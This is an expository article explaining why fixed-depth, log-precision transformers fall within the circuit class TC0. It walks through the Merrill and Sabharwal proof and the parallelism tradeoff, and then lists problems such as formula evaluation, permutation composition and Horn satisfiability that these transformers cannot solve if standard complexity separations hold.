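# TC0 upper bounds on log-precision transformers and the assumptions behind them

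## Transformers, threshold circuits and the classes AC0, TC0 and NC1

A transformer is a neural network that takes text, cut into tokens, and returns an output such as a yes/no answer or a guess at the next token. Almost all current large language models are built on transformers. Since about 2020, researchers have used circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that sorts problems by the logic circuits needed to solve them, to work out which problems a transformer can solve at all, however well it is trained. Their best-known results are upper bounds showing that if the number of layers is fixed and the arithmetic is not too precise, everything the network can compute in one run lies in TC0, a class of problems low in the usual ranking of difficulty.

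### The forward pass as a function of n tokens

The input is a string $w = w_1 w_2 \dots w_n$ of $n$ tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A forward pass runs the network once on these tokens to produce one output, without feeding any generated token back in. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) divide the forward pass into an input layer, a fixed number of hidden layers and an output layer.

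The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It adds two vectors, one that depends on the token and one that depends only on where the token stands:

$$h_i^{0} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$$

WE is the word embedding, and PE is the position embedding, which lets later layers distinguish two texts that have the same tokens in a different order.

Each hidden layer then takes $n$ vectors and returns $n$ new ones, in two moves. The first is attention. Three learned matrices turn every vector $h_i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of query $i$ with key $j$, divided by a constant, gives a score $s_{ij}$, which measures how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the weights define an average of the values:

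$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

A layer usually has several such sums side by side, its attention heads. The second move is local. A function $f$, the same at every position, combines the head outputs at position $i$ with the old vector at position $i$:

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = f(a_{i1}, \dots, a_{ik}, h_i^{\ell})$$

This compact form comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which also contains the central theorem. In a real model, $f$ is a small feed-forward network plus steps that add the old vector back in and rescale the result, but the theorem doesn't depend on these details. It matters more that $f$ does not read other positions directly, so information moves between positions only through the attention sums.

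The output layer takes one vector, usually the last, reduces it to a single number and converts this to a probability. The network accepts the input if the probability is at least one half and rejects it otherwise.

The whole pass therefore composes a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the input. A longer input means more vectors, and the number of scores per head grows as $n^2$, but the matrices stay the same. Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that $n$ is not a parameter of the transformer, so the same network can process inputs of any length, as a finite automaton can.

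Models that generate text add a mask that lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The last position can still draw on the entire input. Choosing the next token means choosing among finitely many options, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that results about yes/no answers carry over to this choice. Their setting does not cover models that go on to read their own earlier output.

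### Recognising a language

Complexity theory mostly studies yes/no questions, and it represents each question as the set of strings for which the answer is yes. Such a set is called a formal language. For example, the question "does this string contain more 1s than 0s?" becomes the set of all bit strings with more 1s than 0s. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰*, defines what it means for a transformer to solve such a question. Let $T(w)$ be the single number that the transformer computes from a string $w$, before any squashing function is applied. The transformer recognises the language $L$ if $T(w) > 0$ for every string $w$ in $L$ and $T(w) < 0$ for every string outside it.

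Because the definition requires a correct answer on every string, a transformer that gets even one string wrong, whatever its length, does not recognise the language. The definition concerns what a transformer could compute with some choice of weights, not whether training would find them. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) calls the first expressivity and the second trainability. Trainability requires expressivity, because training can only find weights that exist.

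A transformer with one layer and one head can recognize majority, the language of bit strings with more 1s than 0s, if we consider only strings of odd length to avoid ties. Its query matrix is zero, so all scores are equal and softmax gives each of the $n$ positions weight $1/n$. The value at each position is the bit itself, so the attention sum is the fraction of 1s in the string, which is 3/5 for 10110. The local function subtracts 1/2, and the result is positive exactly when the 1s are in the majority. The same weights work at every odd length.

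The numbers need more precision as the string grows. In the two closest cases, the string has $(n+1)/2$ or $(n-1)/2$ ones, and the two averages differ by $1/n$. Telling them apart takes roughly $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. This is one reason to assume log precision, under which every number in the network has $O(\log n)$ bits, meaning at most a constant times $\log n$.

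The theory covers strings of every length, although real models have a maximum input length. Strobl and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a maximum would make every language finite, and many of the distinctions between classes would then vanish, because a large enough lookup table can decide any finite language. They add that the maximum keeps growing in practice, and cite the 128,000 tokens of GPT-4 Turbo. Their argument justifies the abstraction as a way to compare problems, but leaves open how much we can learn about a model at one length from a theorem about all lengths.

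### Circuits and circuit families

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Bits enter at the inputs, each gate computes one bit from the bits that reach it, and one gate supplies the output. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

The formula $(x_1 \wedge \neg x_2) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_2)$ computes whether exactly one of the bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, where $\wedge$ is AND, $\vee$ is OR and $\neg$ is NOT. As a circuit, it has two NOT gates, two AND gates and one OR gate, so its size is 5. Its depth is 3 because the longest path runs through a NOT, an AND and the OR.

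A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so no single circuit can recognise a language with strings of many lengths. Complexity theorists instead use a circuit family, a sequence $C_1, C_2, C_3, \dots$ in which $C_n$ handles strings of length $n$. Tokens can be given to a circuit by encoding each one in a fixed number of bits. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens needs 15 bits per token, so a prompt of $n$ tokens needs $15n$ input wires.

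A circuit family can contain unrelated circuits for different input lengths, whereas a transformer uses the same weights for every length. The stronger theorems therefore require the family to be uniform, meaning that a single simple procedure describes all its circuits.

Size and depth become functions of $n$, and the classes below limit both. A limit on depth alone would not exclude any yes/no question about $n$ bits, because a circuit of depth 3 can check the input against a list of all the strings whose answer is yes, using one AND gate per string and one OR gate to combine the results. That list can have as many as $2^{100}$ entries, about $10^{30}$, when the input is 100 bits long. The classes rule out such large circuits by requiring polynomial size, which means at most $n^c$ gates for some constant $c$ on all but the shortest inputs.

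### Three circuit classes

AC0, TC0 and NC1 all require polynomial size. They differ in the gates and in the depth:

| Class | Gates | Inputs per gate | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT | any number | constant |
| TC0 | AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates | any number | constant |
| NC1 | AND, OR, NOT | at most two | $O(\log n)$ |

The digit in each name is the power of $\log n$ that limits the circuit's depth. AC0 and TC0 circuits therefore have constant depth, since $(\log n)^0 = 1$, and NC1 circuits have logarithmic depth.

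Checking whether a string contains a 1 is in AC0, because a single OR gate with $n$ inputs does it at depth 1 for any $n$. With two-input gates, it would take a tree of ORs about $\log_2 n$ levels deep. AC0 also contains less trivial problems, such as adding or comparing two binary numbers.

AC0 circuits cannot count the 1s in their input. One way to compute the majority of five bits with AND and OR gates is to give each of the ten possible triples of bits an AND gate and join the results with an OR. For 101 bits, the same method needs about $2 \times 10^{29}$ AND gates. Other constructions use fewer gates, but still too many for AC0. In the early 1980s, Miklós Ajtai and, independently, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd.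 The same holds for majority.

TC0 removes this obstacle by adding a gate that counts. A threshold gate tests whether at least $k$, or at most $k$, of its inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal give the example of an "at most 3" gate on the bits 110011, which returns 0 because four of the bits are 1. Majority of five bits is now one gate with $k = 3$, here on the string from the transformer example:

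```
x1 = 1 ───┐
x2 = 0 ───┤
x3 = 1 ───┼───[ at least 3 inputs are 1 ]───> 1
x4 = 1 ───┤
x5 = 0 ───┘
```

OR, AND and NOT gates are special cases of threshold gates. OR is "at least 1", AND on n inputs is "at least n", and NOT is "at most 0" on a single input. TC0 therefore contains AC0.

A threshold circuit can compute parity in three levels. For each odd number $k$ up to $n$, one gate tests for at least $k$ ones, another tests for at most $k$, and an AND of the two detects exactly $k$ ones. An OR over all odd $k$ then gives the parity. For five bits, the circuit uses six threshold gates, three ANDs and one OR. Majority gates can simulate threshold gates if some of their inputs are constants, so small constant-depth circuits for majority would yield small constant-depth circuits for parity. Since parity is not in AC0, majority is not either. TC0 also contains sorting and integer multiplication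 and division.

A threshold gate and an attention average compute nearly the same thing. In the majority transformer, an average over all positions followed by a comparison with 1/2 did the job of the gate in the drawing. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a paper on when a transformer can do without intermediate reasoning, draws the parallel in general terms: a transformer can represent an average over all $n$ positions accurately enough to count with $O(\log n)$ bits, but not with a constant number of bits. For an upper bound, a circuit must simulate the transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a circuit needs threshold gates to reproduce such averages, which is why the bound for log precision is TC0 and not the smaller AC0.

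NC1 has no counting gates and allows each gate at most two inputs, but its depth may grow logarithmically with the input length, so doubling the length adds a constant number of levels. The standard example is evaluating a Boolean formula that contains constants and no variables. Chiang uses $(0 \wedge \neg 1) \vee (\neg 0 \wedge 1)$, which is true because the left bracket is 0 and the right bracket is 1. A formula of length $n$ can nest almost as deep as it is long, so evaluating it from the inside out can take about $n$ sequential steps. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that logarithmic depth is enough and that the problem is complete for NC1, which means that every other problem in the class reduces to it by a very simple translation.

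Chiang distinguishes computing a formula's truth value from checking whether the formula is well formed. Checking the syntax amounts to matching brackets, which transformers with either average-hard or softmax attention can do. They cannot compute the truth value if TC0 and NC1 are different classes.

### From AC0 to polynomial time

Two larger classes come from ordinary step-by-step computation. P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. L contains the problems that a program can solve with very little memory. The definition in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) allows the machine to read its input freely but to use at most $c \log n$ cells of working memory, for some constant $c$. That is room for a few pointers into the input and a few counters. For uniform circuit families, the five classes form a chain:

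$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{L} \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

TC0 lies inside NC1 because circuits of two-input gates can count in logarithmic depth. To count the ones among $n$ bits, the circuit repeatedly replaces three binary numbers with two that have the same sum. Each replacement takes constant depth because no carry has to propagate. Each round cuts how many numbers remain by a third, so $O(\log n)$ rounds reduce the $n$ bits to two short numbers. The circuit then adds these and compares the sum with the gate's threshold $k$. Since a TC0 circuit has constant depth, replacing every threshold gate this way gives a circuit of depth $O(\log n)$.

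NC1 lies inside L because a machine can evaluate a shallow circuit without storing it. The machine starts at the output gate and works backwards one branch at a time, storing only which branch it took at each level and the result of a branch it has finished. This takes a few bits for each of $O(\log n)$ levels. The machine recomputes each gate's connections from the uniform description of the circuit whenever it needs them.

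The last inclusion holds because a machine with $c \log n$ cells has only polynomially many possible configurations. If it repeats one, it loops forever, so a machine that halts does so in polynomial time.

Of the inclusions AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1, only the first is known to be strict, because majority and parity are in TC0 but not in AC0. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P.

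### Few steps in series, many in parallel

If every gate of a circuit has its own processor, all gates whose inputs are ready can fire at once, so the running time depends only on the circuit's depth, while its size measures the amount of hardware. With constant depth and polynomial size, a longer input may require much more hardware, but never a longer chain of dependent steps. A transformer's forward pass is parallel in the same way. Within a layer, the $n^2$ attention scores do not depend on one another, and neither do the $n$ local updates. Only the layers must run in sequence, and their number is fixed. A recurrent network, the older design for text, must compute the state after token $i-1$ before the state after token $i$, so its chain of steps grows with the text. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at large scale also limits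 what they can compute. They call this the parallelism tradeoff and conjecture that it applies to any architecture as parallel as the transformer.

Their theorem is that for every fixed-depth transformer whose numbers have $O(\log n)$ bits, a uniform TC0 circuit family computes the same function. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small constant-depth circuit. Chiang lists five such results from 2022 and 2023. All five assume $O(\log n)$ bits and place the transformer in TC0, but they differ in the type of attention and in how uniform the circuits are. These results are upper bounds, so they do not show that transformers can solve every problem in TC0.

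## How a log-precision transformer is turned into a threshold circuit

Most functions in a forward pass take as input the vectors of only one or two positions. With log precision, these vectors have so few bits that a circuit can store each function as a lookup table over all its possible inputs. The exception is the attention sum, which depends on all $n$ positions and requires threshold gates. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses this difference. Logarithms in this section are base 2.

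### Functions with p bits

Merrill and Sabharwal call a function *p-precision* if its inputs and output have at most $p$ bits each and a Turing machine can compute it in $p$ bits of memory. The memory limit rules out functions that use longer numbers internally and shorten only the result. In a p-precision transformer, the embedding, the function that scores a pair of positions, and the local function $f$ are all p-precision. A log-precision transformer has $p = c \log n$ for some constant $c$.

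The $p$ bits together hold all the entries of the vector at a position. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the number of entries does not grow with $n$, but it makes $c$ large for real models. A model with 4,096 numbers per position and 16 bits per number has 65,536 bits at each position. For an input of 1,024 tokens, where $\log n = 10$, $c$ is about 6,554. The examples below use $c = 2$.

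With $c \log n$ bits, a vector can store its own position and pointers to a constant number of other positions, but not the entire input. On a long text, the network therefore has to spread the work over many positions. Merrill and Sabharwal argue that real models are similarly limited, since their numbers have 16 or 32 bits and GPT-3 already read 2,048 tokens.

### A lookup table for every small function

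Suppose a function adds 1 to a two-bit number, mapping 00 to 01, 01 to 10, 10 to 11 and 11 to 00. A circuit can compute it with one AND gate for each of the four possible inputs, where each gate outputs 1 only on its own input. Two OR gates then produce the result. The left bit is 1 if the input was 01 or 10, and the right bit is 1 if it was 00 or 10. Two NOT gates supply the negated inputs, so the circuit has eight gates and depth 3.

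The same construction works for any function. Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank used it in an earlier proof about hard attention, and Merrill and Sabharwal adapted it so that all output bits share the same AND gates. For a function from $c \log n$ bits to $m$ bits, the circuit has depth 3 and at most

$$n^c + c \log n + m$$

gates. The leading term counts the AND gates, one for each of the $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs. The other terms count the NOT gates and the OR gates.

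For $n = 1{,}024$ and $c = 2$, a vector has 20 bits, so a function of one vector needs 1,048,576 AND gates. The score function takes two vectors, or 40 bits, so its table has $2^{40}$ entries, about $10^{12}$. The circuit needs a separate copy of this table for each of the $n^2$ pairs of positions, for a total of about $10^{18}$ gates. Such a circuit is impractical, but its size is still polynomial in $n$, because $2^{40} = n^4$ and the copies together have about $n^6$ gates.

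Lena Strobl, who reuses the lemma in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023), points out that it does not place the tabulated function itself in TC0. The circuit's size is exponential in the number of bits the function reads, and is polynomial in the length of the text only because that number is small. For example, AC0 circuits cannot multiply two $n$-bit integers, because such a circuit could be used to compute parity (Kayal and Hegde, *Topics in Complexity Theory*, lecture notes, 2015). But a table of AND and OR gates can multiply the numbers inside a log-precision transformer, which have only $c \log n$ bits.

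### Adding n numbers at once

Merrill and Sabharwal write an attention head as two sums:

$$Z_i = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n} s(h_i, h_j), \qquad a_i = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n} \frac{s(h_i, h_j)}{Z_i}\, h_j$$

Here $s$ already includes the exponential of the softmax, so dividing by $Z_i$ gives the attention weights. The value matrix is missing because it can be applied to the average instead of to each term, and the proof includes it in $f$. The circled plus stands for addition with a limited number of bits.

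A table for these sums would be too large. With 20 bits from each of 1,024 positions, the input has 20,480 bits, so the table would have more than $10^{6000}$ entries. No constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute the sums either. As Kayal and Hegde explain, the last binary digit of a sum of $n$ integers is 1 exactly when an odd number of them end in 1. Any circuit that adds $n$ integers therefore also computes parity, which is not in AC0.

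Each number to be added is a float with value $m \cdot 2^e$, where the mantissa $m$ and exponent $e$ are signed integers of $p/2$ bits each. If the exponents differ widely, the exact sum can need far more than $p$ bits. For example, $2^{100}$ and 1 both have short mantissas, but their sum has 101 binary digits. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore define the sum with truncation. The circuit multiplies every float by the same power of two, large enough to make them all integers, adds the integers exactly, and then cuts the total to a float by keeping only the leading digits.

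For example, suppose we add 4 and eight copies of 1/8, using floats with three-bit mantissas and exponents no lower than −3. Multiplying by 8 gives 32 and eight 1s, whose exact sum is 40, or 101000 in binary. Truncating this to its three leading digits removes only zeros, and dividing by 8 gives the correct answer, 5. Truncating after every addition gives 4 instead, because 32 + 1 is 33, or 100001, which truncates back to 32, and each later 1/8 is lost in the same way. Chiang also rounds once, at the end, but notes that Li and colleagues argue for rounding after each addition.

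The intermediate integers in this procedure are long. In the definition, the multiplier is $2^{2^{p/2}-1}$, which is $2^{1023}$ for $p = 20$, and the resulting integers have up to 2,058 bits. In general, their length is roughly $2 \cdot 2^{p/2} = 2n^{c/2}$ bits, which is polynomial in $n$ because $p = c \log_2 n$. If $p$ grew in proportion to $n$, the integers would be exponentially long. Chiang's proof for such higher precision avoids such long integers by adding the floats in blocks with similar exponents.

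To add many integers in constant depth, a threshold circuit counts the 1s in each column of digits. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Arithmetic and Threshold Circuits*, use column counts to add many short numbers. Take 6, 3, 7, 5 and 2:

| | fours | twos | ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1s in the column | 3 | 4 | 3 |

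The sum is $3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 1 = 23$. Separate groups of threshold gates compute the counts in parallel. The circuit must then combine the counts into one binary number, which is harder for long integers because a carry may depend on all the columns to its right.

Kayal and Hegde solve this by computing every carry directly from the input. To find the carry into the fours column, the circuit adds up the columns to its right, getting $4 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 1 = 11$ in the example. Since 11 contains two whole fours, the carry is 2. The circuit finds the carry by comparing the total with fixed bounds, using threshold gates that weight a bit in the twos column by 2, a bit in the fours column by 4, and so on. With $n$ numbers, a carry is always less than $n$, so it has at most about $\log n$ bits. The circuit therefore needs only about $n$ comparisons to get the one carry bit it needs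 next.

Once it has computed all the carries, the circuit computes each digit of the sum as the parity of the bits in its column and the last bit of the carry into that column. The fours column contains three 1s, and the carry of 2 ends in 0, so the fours digit of 23 is 1. The whole circuit adds $n$ $n$-bit integers at depth 5 with $O(n^3)$ gates, and Kayal and Hegde say that smaller circuits exist. Unlike the threshold gates of the previous section, Kayal and Hegde's gates give different weights to different inputs, but Barrington and Maciel note that circuits with such weights are still in TC0.

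Cutting the exact sum back to $p$ bits takes only AND and OR gates, because the circuit just has to find the leading 1 and copy the digits after it. If the sum is too large for any float, the circuit outputs the largest float. Otherwise, the cut introduces a relative error of at most $2^{-p/2+2}$, or about 0.4% for $p = 20$.

### Stacking the layers

The circuit for one layer connects these parts. The table below lists them for a layer with one head, again using $n = 1{,}024$ and $c = 2$. Here $d_\oplus$ is the depth of the addition circuit, including the conversions from and to floats.

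| Part of the layer | Copies | Bits read by each copy | Method | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s(h_i, h_j)$ | $n^2$ | 40 | lookup table | 3 |
| $Z_i$ | $n$ | 20,480 | threshold addition | $d_\oplus$ |
| $s(h_i, h_j)\,h_j / Z_i$ | $n^2$ | 60 | lookup table | 3 |
| $a_i$ | $n$ | 20,480 | threshold addition | $d_\oplus$ |
| $f(a_i, h_i)$ | $n$ | 40 | lookup table | 3 |

All copies of a part run in parallel, so they add to the circuit's size but not its depth. Extra heads also run in parallel, but $f$ then reads more bits. With 12 heads, it reads 13 vectors, or 260 bits, and its table grows to $n^{26}$ entries. The exponent depends on the number of heads, which is fixed, so the size remains polynomial.

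One layer therefore has depth $9 + 2d_\oplus$. The embedding takes another lookup table, with depth 3, and a transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

For two layers, this is $21 + 4d_\oplus$. Merrill and Sabharwal do not give a number for $d_\oplus$. If we allow three levels for turning floats into integers, five for the sum, as in Kayal and Hegde's circuit, and three for the final truncation, then $d_\oplus = 11$ and the two-layer transformer becomes a circuit of depth 65. A hundred layers would give a depth of 3,103. These figures are rough, since replacing the weighted gates with plain ones would add some levels, but the depth does not depend on $n$. The size does, but it is polynomial in $n$ because the circuit is made of polynomially many pieces, each of polynomial size. The transformer therefore computes a function in TC0.

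So far, the argument shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each length. In the same paper, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a machine with $O(\log n)$ memory can write out the circuit for length $n$, which makes the family logspace-uniform. Only this step uses the memory limit in the definition of p-precision, because the machine has to compute each table entry while writing the circuit.

### Any score function and any local function

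A lookup table can store any function of the right size, so the proof uses no special properties of dot products, softmax or feed-forward networks. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their definition does not require $s$ and $f$ to have the form they take in a transformer. The theorem applies to every fixed-depth network, including real log-precision transformers, in which positions exchange information through weighted sums of $O(\log n)$ bits and $s$ and $f$ need no more than logarithmic memory.

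Some members of this larger family are stronger than a real layer of the same size. As in the majority example, one head can bring the fraction of 1s to the last position. The local function there can work out the count and look up whether it is odd, so a single layer computes parity. In exact arithmetic, a standard feed-forward network cannot perform that lookup for all $n$. If it uses ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, the graph of its output against the count has a fixed number of straight pieces, but the correct answer changes each time the count increases by one.

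With local functions this powerful, everything depends on how many bits attention can deliver to a position. Merrill, Sabharwal and Noah Smith show this in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021), the predecessor of the parallelism paper. They drop the bit limit and let the network compute with exact fractions. Their embedding gives a 1 at position $i$ the value $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prime number, and a 0 the value 0. One attention head adds these values. For the string 10110, the sum is

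$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{7} = \frac{59}{70}$$

The denominator is $2 \cdot 5 \cdot 7$, the product of the first, third and fourth primes, so it identifies the positions of the 1s. A single vector contains the entire string, and an arbitrary local function can answer any yes/no question about it, including questions that no algorithm can decide. The denominator can have on the order of $n \log n$ bits. A log-precision transformer must cut the sum to $O(\log n)$ bits, which loses most of the string. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith call the construction unrealistic because of its prime-number embedding and unlimited local function, but it explains why the proof can place few restrictions on $f$ but must strictly limit the number of bits.

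One reason to expect the bound to be loose is that the lookup argument, which lets the theorem cover so many networks, ignores whatever is specific to transformers. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) instead analyse the actual components, including query and key matrices, normalisation and a feed-forward network. They reuse the addition circuit from the earlier proof and again get a TC0 bound, but with a stricter uniformity condition. As a result, every log-precision transformer corresponds to a sentence in a logic that has the usual "for all" and "there exists" and can also express "for at least half of all positions $i$, token $i$ is b".

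The reverse does not follow, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences of this logic have no matching transformer. They conjecture that describing a transformer never requires nesting more than two such quantifiers, whereas the logic allows any fixed number. Nobody had proved this when they wrote, so their evidence for a gap is mainly that their proof does not use everything the logic allows.

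The parallelism paper also proves a partial converse. For each $d$, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with $2d$ layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth $d$, provided that the input includes a description of the circuit. This construction does not settle whether fixed weights can replace that description for every problem in TC0.

### The parallelism tradeoff

In the abstract of their paper, Merrill and Sabharwal "speculatively introduce" a parallelism tradeoff, the idea that "any model architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will obey limitations similar to it". If very large models must be parallel to be trainable, their architectures will probably limit them in a similar way, which Merrill and Sabharwal describe as a potential weakness of scaling as a strategy.

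The theorem supports this idea for one family of networks, and extending it to all others is a conjecture. The conjecture also depends on what "as parallelizable" means, which the paper does not define. In complexity theory, the natural measure is circuit depth, and constant depth is a very strict requirement. An engineer would measure training speed on real hardware, where a few extra rounds of computation may hardly matter.

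*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that neither transformers nor state space models can solve inherently serial problems. State space models are recurrent networks simplified so that they can process a whole text in parallel. Ordinary recurrent networks, chain of thought and repeated layers can solve such problems, but all three give up parallelism.

Work from 2026 shows that recurrent networks lose parallelism gradually as they gain expressive power. In a linear recurrent network, each new state is a linear function of the previous one, so a computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes about $\log n$ rounds instead of $n$ steps, or about 20 rounds for a million tokens. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) places these networks within PNC1, a class slightly above NC1. Nonlinear recurrent networks can solve harder problems,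 including some that are complete for P, but they require notably deeper circuits.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper on language models that combine attention with linear recurrent layers, concludes that transformers "do not sit on the frontier between expressivity and parallelism". Some linear recurrent networks can do state tracking, which means computing the final state after a sequence of updates, in cases that transformers cannot handle if TC0 and NC1 differ. In practice, these networks are about as parallel as transformers, although transformers are better at recalling items from earlier in the text. These results make it hard to maintain a strong version of the tradeoff, in which every model that people can train at scale is confined to TC0. They fit well with the weaker claim that a model with much more serial power needs deeper circuits.

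Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest that the restriction might be useful. A network that can represent fewer functions has fewer wrong ones it could learn during training, so limited parallel computation might help it learn. They say they have no evidence for this and offer it only as another way to read their result. *Olmo Hybrid* gives a reason for doubt, citing recent work which suggests that deep learning already favours simple solutions and that this keeps highly expressive models from overfitting to accidents of their training data. If so, a model would gain little from being unable to express the harder functions.

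## Which problems the bound rules out, and on what unproved assumptions

Merrill and Sabharwal use completeness to find specific problems that log-precision transformers cannot solve, since the TC0 bound alone does not identify any. Suppose a problem X is complete for a class C, as formula evaluation is for NC1. If a log-precision transformer solved X exactly at every length, X would be in uniform TC0. Every other problem in C would then be in uniform TC0 too, because a circuit could translate it into X and then solve X. Therefore, if C is strictly larger than uniform TC0, no log-precision transformer solves X.

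The translation must be simple enough for TC0 circuits to carry out. If it needs a machine with logarithmic memory, then a TC0 circuit for a P-complete problem shows only that P equals L. This is why Merrill and Sabharwal assume L ≠ P in their abstract, though the body of the paper assumes only that uniform TC0 differs from P. The weaker assumption is usually enough. Eric Allender (2023) observes in *Parting Thoughts and Parting Shots* that natural complete problems usually remain complete even when the translation is limited to AC0 circuits.

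The conclusion applies to solving a problem exactly at all input lengths, so a transformer may still solve every short instance. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the result often extends to approximate answers, for problems that theorists have shown are also hard to approximate.

The larger the class C, the safer the assumption that TC0 differs from it. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from P, which contains NC1, but TC0 could differ from P even if it equalled NC1. P is contained in NP, the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and in PSPACE, the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to find the number of solutions.

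| Problem | Complete for | Out of reach if |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a Boolean formula | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Composing permutations of five objects | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Connectivity of two points in an undirected graph | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| Solving linear equations $Ax = b$ | $\mathrm{L}^{\mathrm{C_=L}}$, between L and P | TC0 ≠ $\mathrm{L}^{\mathrm{C_=L}}$ |
| Horn satisfiability | P | TC0 ≠ P |
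| Context-free recognition with the grammar as input | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Propositional satisfiability | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |
| The permanent of a matrix | #P | no assumption |
| Propositional planning | PSPACE | no assumption |

### Permutations of five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row, and each of n instructions rearranges them. A person can find the final order by following the instructions one at a time and remembering only the current order, one of 120 possibilities. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that finding the final order is complete for NC1, so it is as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas.

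His proof turns a formula into a list of instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and applies one of two permutations of five objects, depending on the bit. The whole list leaves the objects where they were if the formula is false, and applies a fixed 5-cycle, which moves all five around a single loop, if it is true.

To combine two formulas with AND, let the list $P$ apply the cycle $\alpha$ when the first formula is true, and let $Q$ apply $\beta$ when the second is true. The lists $P^{-1}$ and $Q^{-1}$ undo them. The combined list runs $P$, $Q$, $P^{-1}$ and $Q^{-1}$ in that order. If the first formula is false, $P$ and $P^{-1}$ do nothing, so $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel. The same happens with the roles reversed if the second formula is false. When both are true, the objects undergo $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\alpha^{-1}$ and $\beta^{-1}$, and with a suitable choice of cycles the result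 is another 5-cycle:

$$\alpha: 1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 5 \to 1$$
$$\beta: 1 \to 3 \to 5 \to 4 \to 2 \to 1$$
$$\text{result}: 1 \to 3 \to 2 \to 5 \to 4 \to 1$$

NOT adds the permutation $\alpha^{-1}$ to the end of the list. The list then leaves the objects in place if the formula being negated is true and applies $\alpha^{-1}$ if it is false. OR can be built from AND and NOT. Relabelling the objects turns any 5-cycle into any other, so the construction can continue at the next level of the formula.

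Each AND at most quadruples the length of the list, so a formula of depth $c \log_2 n$ becomes a list of about $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ instructions, which is polynomial in $n$. With four or fewer objects, repeating the AND construction soon produces the permutation that moves nothing, and the composition problem is in TC0.

A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once, can compose permutations. Barrington and colleagues later proved that every language a finite automaton can recognise is either NC1-complete or in ACC0, the subclass of TC0 that extends AC0 with gates for counting modulo a fixed number. Chiang uses this result to determine which of these languages can be recognised by transformers with average-hard attention, an idealised form that splits its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. With suitable position embeddings, these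 transformers can recognise all the automaton languages in ACC0, such as the one for deciding whether a switch is on after a series of flips. Unless TC0 = NC1, they can recognise none of the NC1-complete ones.

### Horn rules, grammars and linear equations

A Horn formula is a set of facts, rules of the form "if a and b, then c", and prohibitions of the form "not both c and d". Horn satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether they can all hold together. An ordinary program starts from the facts, applies rules until nothing new follows, and then checks the prohibitions. This takes linear time, but one conclusion may trigger the next in a chain as long as the rule set.

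Context-free recognition is the problem of deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string. The P-completeness result concerns grammars that may contain rules producing the empty string. For a fixed grammar, the problem is in a smaller class, which Allender describes using logarithmic-depth circuits whose OR gates can have any number of inputs. Even so, if TC0 ≠ NC1, log-precision transformers cannot recognize the languages of some fixed grammars, because a context-free grammar can generate exactly the true Boolean formulas.

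Merrill and Sabharwal take P-completeness results from *A Compendium of Problems Complete for P (Preliminary)* (1991), by Raymond Greenlaw, James Hoover and Walter Ruzzo. The compendium describes P-complete problems as those that appear to lack highly parallel solutions. If polynomial-size circuits with depth bounded by a power of $\log n$ could solve one of them, similar circuits could solve every problem in P. P-complete problems are therefore probably far outside TC0.

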